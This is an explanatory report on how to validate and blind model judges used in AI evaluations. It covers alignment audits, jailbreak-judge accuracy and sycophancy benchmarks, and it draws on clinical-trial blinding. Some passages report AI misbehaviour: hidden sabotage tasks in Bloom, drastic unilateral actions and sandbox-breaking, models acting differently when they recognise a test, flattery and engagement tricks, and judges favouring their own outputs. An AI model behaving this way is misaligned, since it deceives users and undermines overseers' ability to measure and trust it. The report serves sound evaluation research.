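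But the test was fairly easy. The instructed model received the same description of the quirk that Bloom used to design the evaluation, so it tended to show the behaviour in the form the judge was set up to detect. A behaviour that emerges from training may look different. Most of the planted quirks were also strong, and a judge that can distinguish 0 from 70 percent may not be able to distinguish 10 from 14 percent.

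The flattery team could plant flattery at several rates, such as one reply in 20, one in ten and one in five, and check whether the judge's rate rises accordingly. It should include a version that agrees with everything the user believes but never praises anyone, since the new training may have produced that behaviour.

### Human checks in later audits

Petri, an Anthropic tool released two months before Bloom, searches more broadly for worrying behaviour in scenarios that researchers write. By default, its judge scores each transcript on 36 qualities. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes "misaligned behavior", a catch-all for anything concerning, as one of the hardest to calibrate, because reasonable people will disagree about what it covers. Judges sometimes flagged transcripts for it against the rubric's instructions. Adding other qualities to score, such as "disappointing behavior", sometimes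 reduced the problem. The developers advise users to calibrate the judge on a small set of human-reviewed transcripts before running it on many.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used judges from three companies, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and collected 1,086 scores for each model it tested. It gives no figure for agreement with human readers. After the researchers rewrote the scenarios to make them more realistic, several models seemed to take fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. The researchers read some of the transcripts and found that this was probably because the opportunities to misbehave now came later and among mundane material, so some models missed them. The judges may have scored every transcript correctly, but if nobody had read the transcripts, the lower scores would have looked like better behaviour.

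Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, in May 2026. It had used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. A later version of Bloom runs on Petri. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a model writes both the scenarios and the scoring rubric. The overview mentions no comparison with human labels. Users can edit the scenarios, but they would be wise to read the rubric just as closely, because an error in it would affect every score.

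Automated audits also feature prominently in system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in its card for Claude Opus 5 that the model was its most aligned to date on this audit. In September, it reported a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour for Claude Mythos 5.1. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic supplemented the audit with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and research into the model's internal workings, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These sources are useful, but none of them measures how often the judge and a human reader would give the same score.

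Some newer scores would be difficult for a human reader to check. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses one such score from the Mythos 5.2 system card. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examines each transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 whether the model treated the situation as a test and acted on that. The score was 6 or higher on 43 percent of transcripts. A person with only the conversation couldn't confirm or reject such a score. cheema also criticises the card's wording for leaving it unclear how common this awareness is.

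### Judges of harmful answers

Researchers who test whether a model can be made to give dangerous help usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get at least one harmful answer. A model judge decides which answers are harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges with about 6,600 human labels.

The researchers sent 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, to four open-weight models, directly and with several automated methods for getting past refusals. A judge called StrongREJECT scored all the answers, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. They used a scale from 1, an explicit refusal, to 5, full compliance, and a label of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and paid outside labellers to label 4,272 more. When they reviewed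 90 of the outside labels, they agreed with 95 percent of them.

They then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 answers, half harmful and half harmless according to the human labels, so random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57 percent in the text and 53 percent in a figure caption. Accuracy varied with the model that wrote the answers. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45 percent of the time for answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58 percent for answers from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

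Changing the judges' cut-offs would not have helped much. For JailJudge, one of the four, the probability that a harmful answer from Llama scored higher than a harmless one ranged from 48 to 64 percent, depending on the attack. Agreement among the judges also did not mean that they were right, since on several kinds of request they were nearly unanimous but contradicted the human labels.

False alarms by a model judge can change which attack looks most effective. An attack counts as successful if the judge flags even one answer, so false alarms inflate the success rate most for methods that make thousands of attempts. In one comparison, the attack with the highest success rate fell to last place after a correction for false alarms.

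The paper gives the total number of labels as 6,642 in its abstract and 6,442 in its introduction, but the two batches add up to 6,642. It also reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers but swaps their percentages, giving 78 percent as harmful and 22 percent as harmless. The counts are more likely to be correct, because the paper reports that the number of answers falls at each step from level 1 to level 5, so the two harmless levels must contain at least 40 percent of the answers. If the counts are right, people considered nearly four out of five of the labelled answers harmless, although StrongREJECT had flagged all of them.

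The "near chance" result also describes difficult cases. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 answers, correctly passes 900 plain refusals, and gets 55 of the other 100 right. It is 95.5 percent accurate overall but close to chance on those 100. Schwinn and colleagues left out most of the easy refusals by labelling only answers that StrongREJECT flagged. This was reasonable, since labelling every answer would have used up the budget, but it means that their accuracy figures don't describe all outputs. It also means that no human saw the harmful answers StrongREJECT failed to flag, even if it missed an entire style of them.

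The result may not extend to recent general-purpose models given a detailed rubric, because the four judges tested were all dedicated classifiers from 2024 or earlier. Part of the disagreement may also come from differing definitions of harm. The labellers counted partial help with heavy caveats as harmful, so a classifier trained on a narrower definition would lose accuracy on those answers even if it applied its own definition perfectly.

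Schwinn and colleagues offer a set of 41 requests on which the judges averaged 70 percent. They chose these requests because the judges had been accurate on them, so some of the improvement would probably disappear on new answers. A benchmark limited to requests that are easy to judge also leaves out subtler harms.

### The same classifier on familiar data

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) retested the HarmBench classifier in June 2026, along with three small general models given a short prompt. The test set had 596 answers, each labelled by three people. Gao's figures imply that about 270 answers, or 45 percent, were harmful by majority vote. The last column, also derived from those figures, gives the share of answers that each judge flagged.

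| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | Accuracy | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 3% |

A researcher could therefore report that 53 percent or 3 percent of the same answers were harmful, depending on the judge. The judges differ in how many harmful answers they miss, and the two Qwen models missed more than four-fifths of them. All four judges have a precision above 0.80, so someone who checked only the flagged answers would think the judges were similarly good.

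Gao didn't tune the prompts, and the three general models are small and date from 2024, so their low sensitivity is weak evidence about current judges. The classifier was 90 percent accurate on these 596 answers, which its developers had put together to validate it. Schwinn and colleagues, who used answers from newer models and different attacks, give 45 and 58 percent as examples of its accuracy.

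Unfamiliar answers probably explain part of the fall, but the two studies can't show how much. The answers in Schwinn and colleagues' study had all passed through another judge first, which removed easy cases, and their labellers used a different scale. A cleaner test would apply one rubric to random samples of answers from the old and new models.

### Nine kinds of social behaviour

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used much newer judges on behaviour closer to the flattery team's topic. Its benchmark, first released in May 2026, has 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real conversations with ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.6 judges whether each model's reply breaks particular rules, for example by flattering the user, hiding that the model is an AI, or using tricks to keep the conversation going.

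Six members of the research group labelled 90 replies, with two people labelling each. The judge agreed with a human rater 86.7 percent of the time (kappa 0.71), and two human raters agreed with each other 88.9 percent of the time (kappa 0.76). These figures are comparable because both measure agreement between two individual raters. They suggest that the judge agreed with people nearly as often as people agreed with each other, although the human raters were not independent of the developers.

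The 90 replies were too few to examine each rule separately, so Huang and colleagues ran another study with 20 new replies for each of the nine rules. The table gives kappas for five of the rules and for all nine together.

| Rule broken | Two humans | Claude Opus 4.6 and a human | Gemini 3.1 Pro and a human | GPT-5.4 and a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented personal details | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
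| Human-like speech habits | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Tricks to prolong the chat | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Deference to the user | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Flattery | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| All nine rules | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human raters on invented personal details and human-like speech at least as well as the raters agreed with each other. It did much worse on flattery. Two raters gave the same verdict on 18 of the 20 replies, while the judge matched a rater in 28 of 40 comparisons. The size of the gap is uncertain with so few replies, but all three judges fell short in the same way. Huang and colleagues conclude that the hardest decision in their rubric to automate is whether praise goes beyond what a message deserves.

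Across the full benchmark, pairs of judges agreed with each other about flattery with kappas of 0.68 to 0.82, about twice their kappas with people. The judges seem to share a reading of "flattery" that the human raters don't, and adding more judges would not have revealed this. A team that validated its judge on the average of the nine rules would have approved it and then used it on the flattery rule, one of its weakest.

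The choice of judge hardly affected the ranking of models, but it did change the violation rates. The rankings from any two of the three judges had a correlation of at least 0.96, and all three put Grok 4.7 first and GPT-6 Astra second. GPT-5.4 found more violations than Claude Opus 4.6 for every model, by 2 to 13 percentage points. It flagged 79 percent of replies for tricks to prolong the chat, while Claude flagged 49 percent. Huang and colleagues had revised the rubric until Claude's verdicts matched their own reading, so another judge may read the same words differently. They warn against comparing rates from different judges. The stable ranking is reassuring, but it shows only that the judges agree with each other, and on flattery a shared misreading could produce the same stability.

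### Rare, ambiguous and unfamiliar behaviour

It is hard to validate a judge on rare behaviour because a random sample of transcripts contains few examples of it. Suppose an assistant encourages a delusion in one conversation out of 1,000. If people label 200 random transcripts to check the judge, there is an 82 percent chance that the sample will contain no real cases, and then they can't estimate the judge's sensitivity.

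The usual solution is to have people read what the judge flagged. Anthropic says that Petri's judges pick out the most concerning transcripts for human review. Huang and colleagues did something similar when they searched about 100,000 later turns of real conversations for violations. After several rounds of filtering by models, a manual review removed only 7 of the 280 remaining checks. That is good evidence against frequent false alarms, but it can't show how many violations the models discarded, because the review covered only what they had kept. A team also needs people to read some low-scoring transcripts, and planted cases can help when natural ones are too rare.

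How to improve a judge on an ambiguous behaviour depends on whether people agree with each other about it. Human raters in the EUDAIMONIA study agreed only moderately with each other about deference, so the rubric may need clearer rules or a "both are reasonable" option. They mostly agreed about flattery, but the judges' ratings didn't match theirs. In that case, the team could give the judge examples of replies that people did and didn't consider flattering, then measure agreement again on new replies.

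Unfamiliar behaviour is the hardest to plan for, because validation data can't include what nobody has seen yet. Bloom's sabotage test avoids this problem by design. The researchers tell the model to carry out a hidden harmful task, and the judge reads a description of that task before the transcript. Detecting sabotage that nobody had described would be much harder, and a judge's score on Bloom's test would be a poor guide to how well it would do.

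The flattery team has a mild form of the same problem, because a validation sample from last year's model would not contain any new form of flattery that the training change produced. The team should therefore draw a good share of its human-labelled transcripts from the newest model, and choose them without looking at the judge's scores.

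## Blinding an automated scorer

Blinding means hiding from a rater any information that could sway the score but should not. Knowing which patients received the new treatment can sway the people who score a medical trial, and knowing which transcripts come from the new model may sway a model judge in the same way. Medical researchers have measured the effect of not blinding raters many times, and their results conflict.

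### What trials with human assessors found

In some trials, two assessors rate the same patients, and only one of them knows who received which treatment. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), by the medical researcher Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and his colleagues, examines trials of this kind with yes-or-no outcomes that call for judgement. On average, unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36 percent. Yet the two assessors agreed on 78 percent of assessments in the median trial, and the exaggeration came from misclassifying about 3 percent of patients.

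A few errors can distort a comparison between two models if they all favor the same one. Suppose a blinded judge flags 15 of 100 transcripts from the old model and 10 of 100 from the new one. An unblinded judge that is biased toward finding an improvement flags three more of the old transcripts and clears three of the new ones, for totals of 18 and 7. Only 3 percent of the verdicts have changed, but the difference between the models has grown from 5 percentage points to 11.

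Hróbjartsson's group found similar bias for other kinds of outcome. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* reports that the exaggeration in such reviews ranged from 27 to 68 percent, depending on the type of outcome. In a later update, Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues analysed 66 trials with 9,451 patients and estimated the average exaggeration at 29 percent.

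The conflicting evidence comes from comparing separate trials. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020), known as MetaBLIND, used 142 meta-analyses that each pooled blinded and unblinded trials of the same question, 1,153 trials in all. For outcomes that depend on an observer's judgement, it found that estimated treatment effects did not differ on average between trials with blinded and unblinded assessors. Lack of blinding didn't have a clearly larger effect on more subjective outcomes either. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found the same for reported side effects in 858 trials.

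In the table, a ratio below 1 means the unblinded estimates were more favourable to the treatment. The figures in the first two rows come from *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*.

| Comparison | Ratio, unblinded to blinded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same patients, yes-or-no outcomes | 0.64 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
| Same patients, time until an event | 0.73 | 0.57 to 0.93 |
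| Different trials, MetaBLIND | 1.01 | 0.86 to 1.18 |
| Different trials, side effects | 1.00 | 0.94 to 1.07 |

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because MetaBLIND's interval excludes an average exaggeration of 29 or 36 percent. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* argues that comparing blinded and unblinded assessors within a trial is more reliable than comparing separate trials, since blinded trials may also be larger and better run. MetaBLIND also inferred from published reports who was blinded, and counted unclear cases as unblinded. If some of those assessors were in fact blinded, this would hide part of a real effect. But few trials use both kinds of assessor, and those that do may be the ones in which researchers expected bias.

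Hróbjartsson also worked on MetaBLIND, whose researchers recommended that trials keep blinding while others try to replicate the result. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a later review, rates the evidence that unblinded assessors exaggerate benefits as moderate in certainty when it comes from comparisons within a trial and low when it comes from comparisons between trials.

The within-trial design also suits model judges better than human assessors. A hospital needs a second assessor for every patient, while the flattery team can have its judge score the same transcripts with and without labels for a few dollars. Several groups have now run such experiments.

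### What can tip off a model judge

A human assessor might learn the treatment from a chance remark by a patient. A model judge learns the condition from whatever text the team's software gives it, including text that nobody meant as part of the prompt. For the flattery team, the clues could include these:

| Clue | How it could reach the judge |
|---|---|
| Model or company name | The assistant introduces itself in its first reply |
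| File or column name | The transcripts sit in a folder called "new_model" |
| Condition label | Each record has a field that reads "before" or "after" |
| Order | The old model's transcripts always come first |
| Cost, timing or date | The log lists the price of each reply or the day it was written |
| Expected score | The rubric says that a typical reply should get a 3 |
| Hypothesis | The prompt asks whether the new training reduced flattery |
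| Other judges' scores | An earlier judge's verdicts are in the same file |

The order in which a judge sees outputs can affect its scores even when the order reveals nothing about the condition, because many judges favour one position. The risk from file names and stray data is greatest with agentic judges, which can open files and run commands, and may list the whole folder before they start. A judge that receives one prompt sees only what the team pasted into it.

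### Four answers from one model

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested how a model name affects an agentic judge. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for four answers to each question and put them in a spreadsheet, with a column that credited the answers to Claude Opus 3, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in random order. In each run, a coding agent had to pick the best answer to each of ten questions. They tested two agents, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex running GPT-5.4.

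One model wrote all the answers, so a grader that ignored the names would pick each label 25 percent of the time. Both agents instead favoured the labels of more capable models and, less strongly, those of their own company's models. On general instructions, Claude Code preferred answers labelled Claude Opus 3, and Codex preferred those labelled GPT-4o. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose "Claude Opus 3" in 37 percent of cases and "GPT-4o" in 26 percent. A reader would conclude from these results that Claude Opus 3 was clearly better at proofs, although neither model had written any of them.

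The preference for capable models is well supported, but the company preference is less certain. Codex treated the two leading labels equally on the proofs. A grader might also favour its own company's model as a shortcut, because it judges that model to be better, and not because they share a company. When Betley and colleagues asked the graders to rate the models' abilities, the ratings didn't match the graders' choices. Either kind of bias would distort a comparison between an old model and a new one, so the reason hardly matters for the flattery team.

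The researchers then tried two instructions on the general questions. The softer one told the agent to "load only the columns appropriate for a fair, objective assessment of answer quality". It removed Claude Code's bias but not Codex's, and it left the agent to decide which columns were appropriate. The stricter one told the agent to load only the question and answer columns, which kept the names out of its view, and it removed the bias in both. Deleting the column of names would be safer still, since it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction.

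Reading the graders' reports would not have exposed the problem. A model judge checked 500 runs per grader for any mention of bias or of using the labels, and found none. The check covered only the text the graders wrote for the user, so their reasoning or commands may have shown signs of either.

### "Your own" and "another model"

Model names carry reputations, so it is hard to tell whether a judge that sees them favours itself or a famous name. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* by telling judges only that an item was their "own selection" or came from "another language model".

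They also removed writing style by having models choose story ingredients instead of writing stories, so the judges had no prose to recognise. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients, such as an event or a setting described in one sentence, from a fixed list of 200, and repeated the task 30 times. The same ten models then scored the resulting 300 sets from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

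Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores. Most of this difference reflected the quality of the sets, since a model that chose well got good scores from nearly every judge. Two judges gave almost every set the same one or two scores. After Chae and colleagues excluded those two and adjusted for set quality and each judge's severity, the remaining judges scored their own sets an average of 0.003 points higher, with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

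The second experiment used pairs of sets, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored almost equally when blind. The judge then scored each set under both labels.

| Who made the set | Labelled "your own" | Labelled "another model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label moved the average score by about 0.4 points, and the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under "your own" than under "another model". Six raised scores under the first label and lowered them under the second. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores under "your own", while GPT-5.5 only lowered them under "another model". Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores under both labels, but more under "another model". A correction based on one judge could therefore be wrong for another.

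The effect was smaller on ordinary text. Chae and colleagues repeated the test with 90 research proposals that a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "your own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and it also raised novelty and excitement scores. But it lowered feasibility scores by 0.12 points, so labels don't always raise scores. Neither experiment had human ratings for comparison. The labels were also explicit, so the results don't show how much a judge's scores change when it has to infer the source from the text.

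In practice, self-labels occur when a model grades an answer in the same conversation where it wrote it. The team should at least have the answer graded in a new conversation, without saying who wrote it.

### A blinding procedure

The flattery team can blind its judge in eight steps.

1. **Freeze the outputs.** Collect every transcript before any scoring, lock the files and record a hash of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Otherwise someone who dislikes a score can quietly regenerate the reply.
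2. **Strip identity.** Remove model and company names, dates, costs, response times and condition fields. Search the replies themselves as well, because assistants often name themselves.
3. **Assign coded identifiers.** Give each transcript its own random code. A shared code such as "model A" hides the name but lets a judge that sees several transcripts form an opinion of model A.
4. **Randomise the order.** Mix the old and new transcripts. If the judge compares pairs, run each pair in both orders.
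5. **Keep the key apart.** Store the file that links codes to models where neither the judge nor the person running it can open it. A folder next to the transcripts isn't good enough for an agentic judge.
6. **Score.** Use a new conversation for each transcript or pair, and leave out the hypothesis and all earlier scores.
7. **Unblind.** Save every score and decide which refusals or broken files to exclude, then open the key.
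8. **Test the blinding.** Find out whether the judge could have guessed which model wrote each transcript.

The team also needs to stay blind until step 7. If someone revises the rubric after seeing that the new model scored badly, that person's hopes will influence the judge's instructions, even if the judge has no information about the condition.

Outputs can still contain clues to their source after the names are removed. In *SGHA*, Gharat and Komiyama (2026) used five model judges to compare their system for proposing research problems with three alternatives. They froze all the outputs before judging, hid the systems' names, and matched proposals to systems only after judging. They also put every proposal into the same template, with fields for assumptions, a formal statement and open ambiguities. Fields that a system didn't produce read "not provided". Their own system is designed to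 fill in the formal statement and the ambiguities, so a judge could probably sort the proposals by system just from which fields were missing.

The same blanks may also have lowered scores fairly, because the rubric rewards proposals that list their ambiguities. On how well a proposal states its ambiguities, SGHA averaged 7.61 out of 10 and the main alternative averaged 2.81. A team can't remove a clue like this without also removing part of what it wants to measure, but it can leave out any template field that the rubric doesn't use.

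### Testing whether the judge could guess

An attempt to blind a rater can fail. In its training slides, Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, asks reviewers to check first whether a trial meant to blind its assessors and then whether the blinding worked.

The test takes little effort with a model judge. After saving the scores, the team shows the judge each transcript again in a new conversation and asks whether the old or the new model wrote it. Asking before or during the scoring would draw attention to the information the team wants to hide. The judge needs a few labelled examples from each model, because the words "old" and "new" don't identify the models without them. On 1,000 transcripts not used as examples, half from each model, a judge that only guesses will usually be right between 47 and 53 percent of the time.

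The effect under study can itself reveal which model wrote a transcript, so a higher score doesn't always mean that the blinding failed. Suppose the old model flatters in 14 percent of transcripts and the new one in 6 percent. A judge that answers "old" whenever it sees flattery and "new" otherwise will be right 54 percent of the time. If the judge reaches 65 percent, it must be using other cues. The team can also repeat the test on only the transcripts that the judge scored as free of flattery.

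A judge that can guess which model it is scoring may still score it fairly, so the team should also measure how much knowing the model would change the scores. It can take a few hundred transcripts and have the judge score each one twice, labelled once as "old model" and once as "new model", regardless of which model wrote it. If the labels barely change the scores, recognising the model is probably harmless. If they change the flattery rate by five points, and the models also differ by five points, the team can't rely on its result unless it knows that the judge couldn't tell the models apart.

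The paper should then report how the team blinded the judge. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* reviewed 52 trials, 18 of which relied on ratings by an assessor or clinician. All 18 reported blinded assessors, but five didn't explain how they kept them blind. A study with a model judge can do better by publishing the exact text the judge received for a few items, so that readers can look for clues that could have unblinded it.

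### A worked example from K-Bench

Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, carried out most of these steps on a large scale. They gave nine models, working as agents, the same 178 requests that scientists had sent to K-Dense Web, a commercial research assistant. The requests had no reference answers. Three agentic judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.5, scored all 1,602 results from 0 to 10 on each of eight qualities.

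Each judge received the original request, the final answer, a summary of every tool the model had used and read-only access to the files it had produced. The judges opened an average of four files per result. This access makes the scores more informative, but it also gives the judges more ways to identify the model. The researchers replaced folder names with codes computed from a secret key and removed model and company names from the text. They also withheld the cost per token, because a price can identify a company.

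They locked the results while the judges worked and compared a hash of every folder before and after, which showed that the judges had changed nothing. This check is worth copying whenever a judge can run commands, since an agent that tidies a folder or fixes a bug would change the evidence for the next judge. The panel cost about $1,000, compared with about $3,650 for producing the results, and blinding probably added very little to the panel's cost.

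Brueckner and colleagues acknowledge that removing names does not remove writing style. The summaries of tool use may have been an even better clue to which model wrote an answer. Claude Opus 5 checked its own work about 24 times per run, while Gemma 4 did so about 0.6 times. Some models used a source-checking tool in a third of their runs, and others never used it. A judge with information about these habits could have narrowed down the model from the summaries alone.

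The researchers estimated the bias that remained after blinding from how two of the judges scored their own runs. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, still favoured itself by 0.83 points. This method can't detect a judge's bias towards other models. Qwen3.8 Max, another judge, had no runs of its own to favour because it wasn't one of the nine models tested, but it could still have recognised and favoured another model.

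Blinding also can't show whether a judge's standards are right. The K-Bench rubric defines a score of 8 as work that a scientist in the field would accept with minor edits. Two of the judges gave two models an average score above 8, and the third gave no model an average that high. No person scored any of the results, so nobody knows which judge is closest to what scientists would accept.

### When the prompt contains the expected score

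A prompt can reveal what the judge is expected to find even when it hides every model's name. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found such a leak in their own study, *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*. They showed nine models frames from short animations in which two triangles appear to coax, mock or chase each other, or just drift about. The models described what happened, and three model judges scored each description from 0 to 5 for how much intention it attributed to the triangles. Zhang and colleagues then compared the average scores with published scores for groups of people.

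The judges didn't know which model had written a description, but an audit found that their prompt gave an expected score for each clip, taken from the human results. For clips that suggest mental states, such as one triangle coaxing another, the prompt told judges to expect a 4 or 5 because typical adults had averaged 4.3. The judges were therefore given the same human average that the models were being compared with.

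Zhang and colleagues removed the expected scores from the prompt, left the rest unchanged, and had the same judges rescore the same descriptions. On the clips that suggest mental states, the models' average fell from 2.46 to 2.31. This slightly strengthened the main finding, that the models attributed much less intention to the triangles than typical adults do, because seeing the expected scores had led the judges to score the models closer to the human average. If the study had concluded that models match people, the same leak could have produced that result.

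The researchers published both sets of scores, which lets readers see that the error was small. They could do this easily because they had kept the original descriptions. A human panel that had read the expected scores could not have forgotten them, so the researchers would have needed new raters.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately left two other pieces of information in the prompt, the type of clip and a one-sentence summary of its plot. The human raters in the original research had also known the plot, since nobody can judge whether "the big triangle is coaxing the small one" is an appropriate description without knowing what the animators intended. Because the prompt includes this information, Zhang and colleagues avoid calling their setup double-blind. Including it keeps the comparison with human raters fair but makes comparisons between types of clip less reliable. A model told that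 the triangles are drifting at random may give a low score for intention partly because of that label.

Expected scores can get into the flattery team's prompt through worked examples. If all the examples of flattering replies come from the old model and all the good ones from the new model, the judge may learn to penalise the old model's style. The examples should include both kinds of reply from both models, or come from a different model.

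### Recognising a writer without a name

The team can remove a name with a search, but the remaining words and ideas may still identify the writer. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) tested whether models can identify who wrote a scientific paper from its title and abstract alone. The papers were published after the models' training data ended, and for each one the models chose from the real author and four experts on similar topics. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, picked the right author 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

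Twenty researchers who tried the same task on five papers each were right 11 percent of the time. That is worse than guessing, so chance is a more useful benchmark for the model. Gloire and Mitra attribute the model's success to how authors frame problems rather than to their style. But an abstract contains both, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Topic certainly helped, because the model did much better when the other candidates came from unrelated fields.

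The story experiment by Chae and colleagues gives cleaner evidence that content alone can identify a writer. A simple statistical classifier identified which of the ten models had chosen a set of ingredients 51 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. Yet the blinded judges didn't favour their own sets. A clue can be present in the text without affecting the scores, so the team should test its judge with random labels as well as asking it to guess the writer.

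Having another model rewrite every reply in the same style would hide more of the writer's identity. This may suit research proposals, where the judge scores the idea. It would be a bad choice for the flattery team, because the rewriting could remove the praise the judge is meant to detect. The team could still standardise features that its rubric ignores, such as headings and bullet points, as long as it uses a script that doesn't change the words.

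### Evidence the judge needs

Blinding goes too far if it removes information the judge needs to score an answer correctly. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much missing evidence harms scoring on seven public benchmarks. They call a judge "blind" when it can't see the material an answer had to respect, such as a source article or a set of instructions. This is almost the opposite of blinding in a clinical trial, where the assessor examines the patient fully but doesn't know the treatment.

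In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant had three passages to work from and replied that they didn't give enough information. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the same judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

On one benchmark of such claims, three judges without the source had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.57 to 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. With the source, they reached 0.78 to 0.80. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for the missing source.

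A judge without the evidence can also worsen a system that acts on its advice. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers to tasks with strict requirements, such as a word limit. Its first answers met 84 percent of the requirements. After feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the task, the revised answers met 70 percent. Telling the model to revise without feedback gave 87 percent. Few real judges would lack the whole task, though the harm was nearly as great when the judge saw the user's request but not the requirements.

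Giving a judge more material isn't always better. With only the most relevant 11 percent of the source, a judge still found 98 percent of the errors it found with the whole source. For news summaries, adding a correct reference summary undid most of the precision gained by providing the article, perhaps because judges treated acceptable differences from the reference as errors. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer. Most of the researchers' numerical predictions failed, so these measured effects are a better guide than the theory behind them. A short, relevant extract is also easier to blind because there is less text in which a name or date could be overlooked.

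The team can hide any information that could be different without changing the correct score. The same reply is equally flattering whichever model wrote it, so the team can hide the model's name, the date and the price. But "Your costs look realistic" may be honest or flattering depending on the business plan, so the judge must see what the user wrote. If the user makes a claim about drug doses, the judge should also get a reliable source on doses.

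A judge sometimes needs the model's name to score a reply. If a user asks the assistant which company made it, a judge that scores honesty has to compare the reply with the true answer. Replacing every company name with the same placeholder would make a false reply look the same as a true one. The team could leave such transcripts out of the blinded set and report them separately.

The hardest details to blind are those that the judge needs for scoring but that may also reveal the model. In K-Bench, for example, the judge needs the record of tool use to tell whether a model really ran the test it describes. The team can score a sample with and without such a detail. If the difference between the models stays the same, the team can use whichever version gives more accurate scores. If the difference changes, people who don't know the condition should read the transcripts whose scores changed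 and decide whether the judge used the detail to assess the work or to identify the model.

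## Errors that blinding leaves in place

A judge can score wrongly even when it doesn't know which model it is scoring. It may share the model's misconceptions, or the developer may have trained the model to get high scores from that judge. Researchers can also bias the result of a perfectly blinded run by choosing afterwards which judge's scores to report.

### Mistakes that the judge and the model share

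Suppose a user wrongly says that two medicines are safe to take together, and the assistant agrees. A judge model that learned the same error from similar training data will mark the reply as correct, whether or not the reply's author is hidden.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 models make the same mistakes. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made the same mistakes more often, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

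Shared misconceptions are one source of differential error. If the judge shares more of them with the new assistant than with the old one, it will miss more of the new assistant's errors and make the new training look better than it is.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. They measured this resemblance as the overlap in mistakes beyond what the models' accuracy alone would produce. They also found that mistakes grow more alike as models become more capable, so replacing an old judge with a stronger one may not remove the bias.

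### Self-preference and real quality

A judge that gives its own answers high scores may be right, because some models write better answers. Self-preference is the part of the judge's preference that quality doesn't explain. To measure it, a team needs a reference from outside the judge's model family, usually human ratings.

In a hypothetical contest, people prefer model A's reply to model B's 58 percent of the time. When model A is the judge, it picks its own replies 65 percent of the time, 7 points more than people do. When model B is the judge, it picks A's replies 50 percent of the time, 8 points less than people do. Without the human votes, a team would know that the two judges differ by 15 points but not how much each one favours its own replies.

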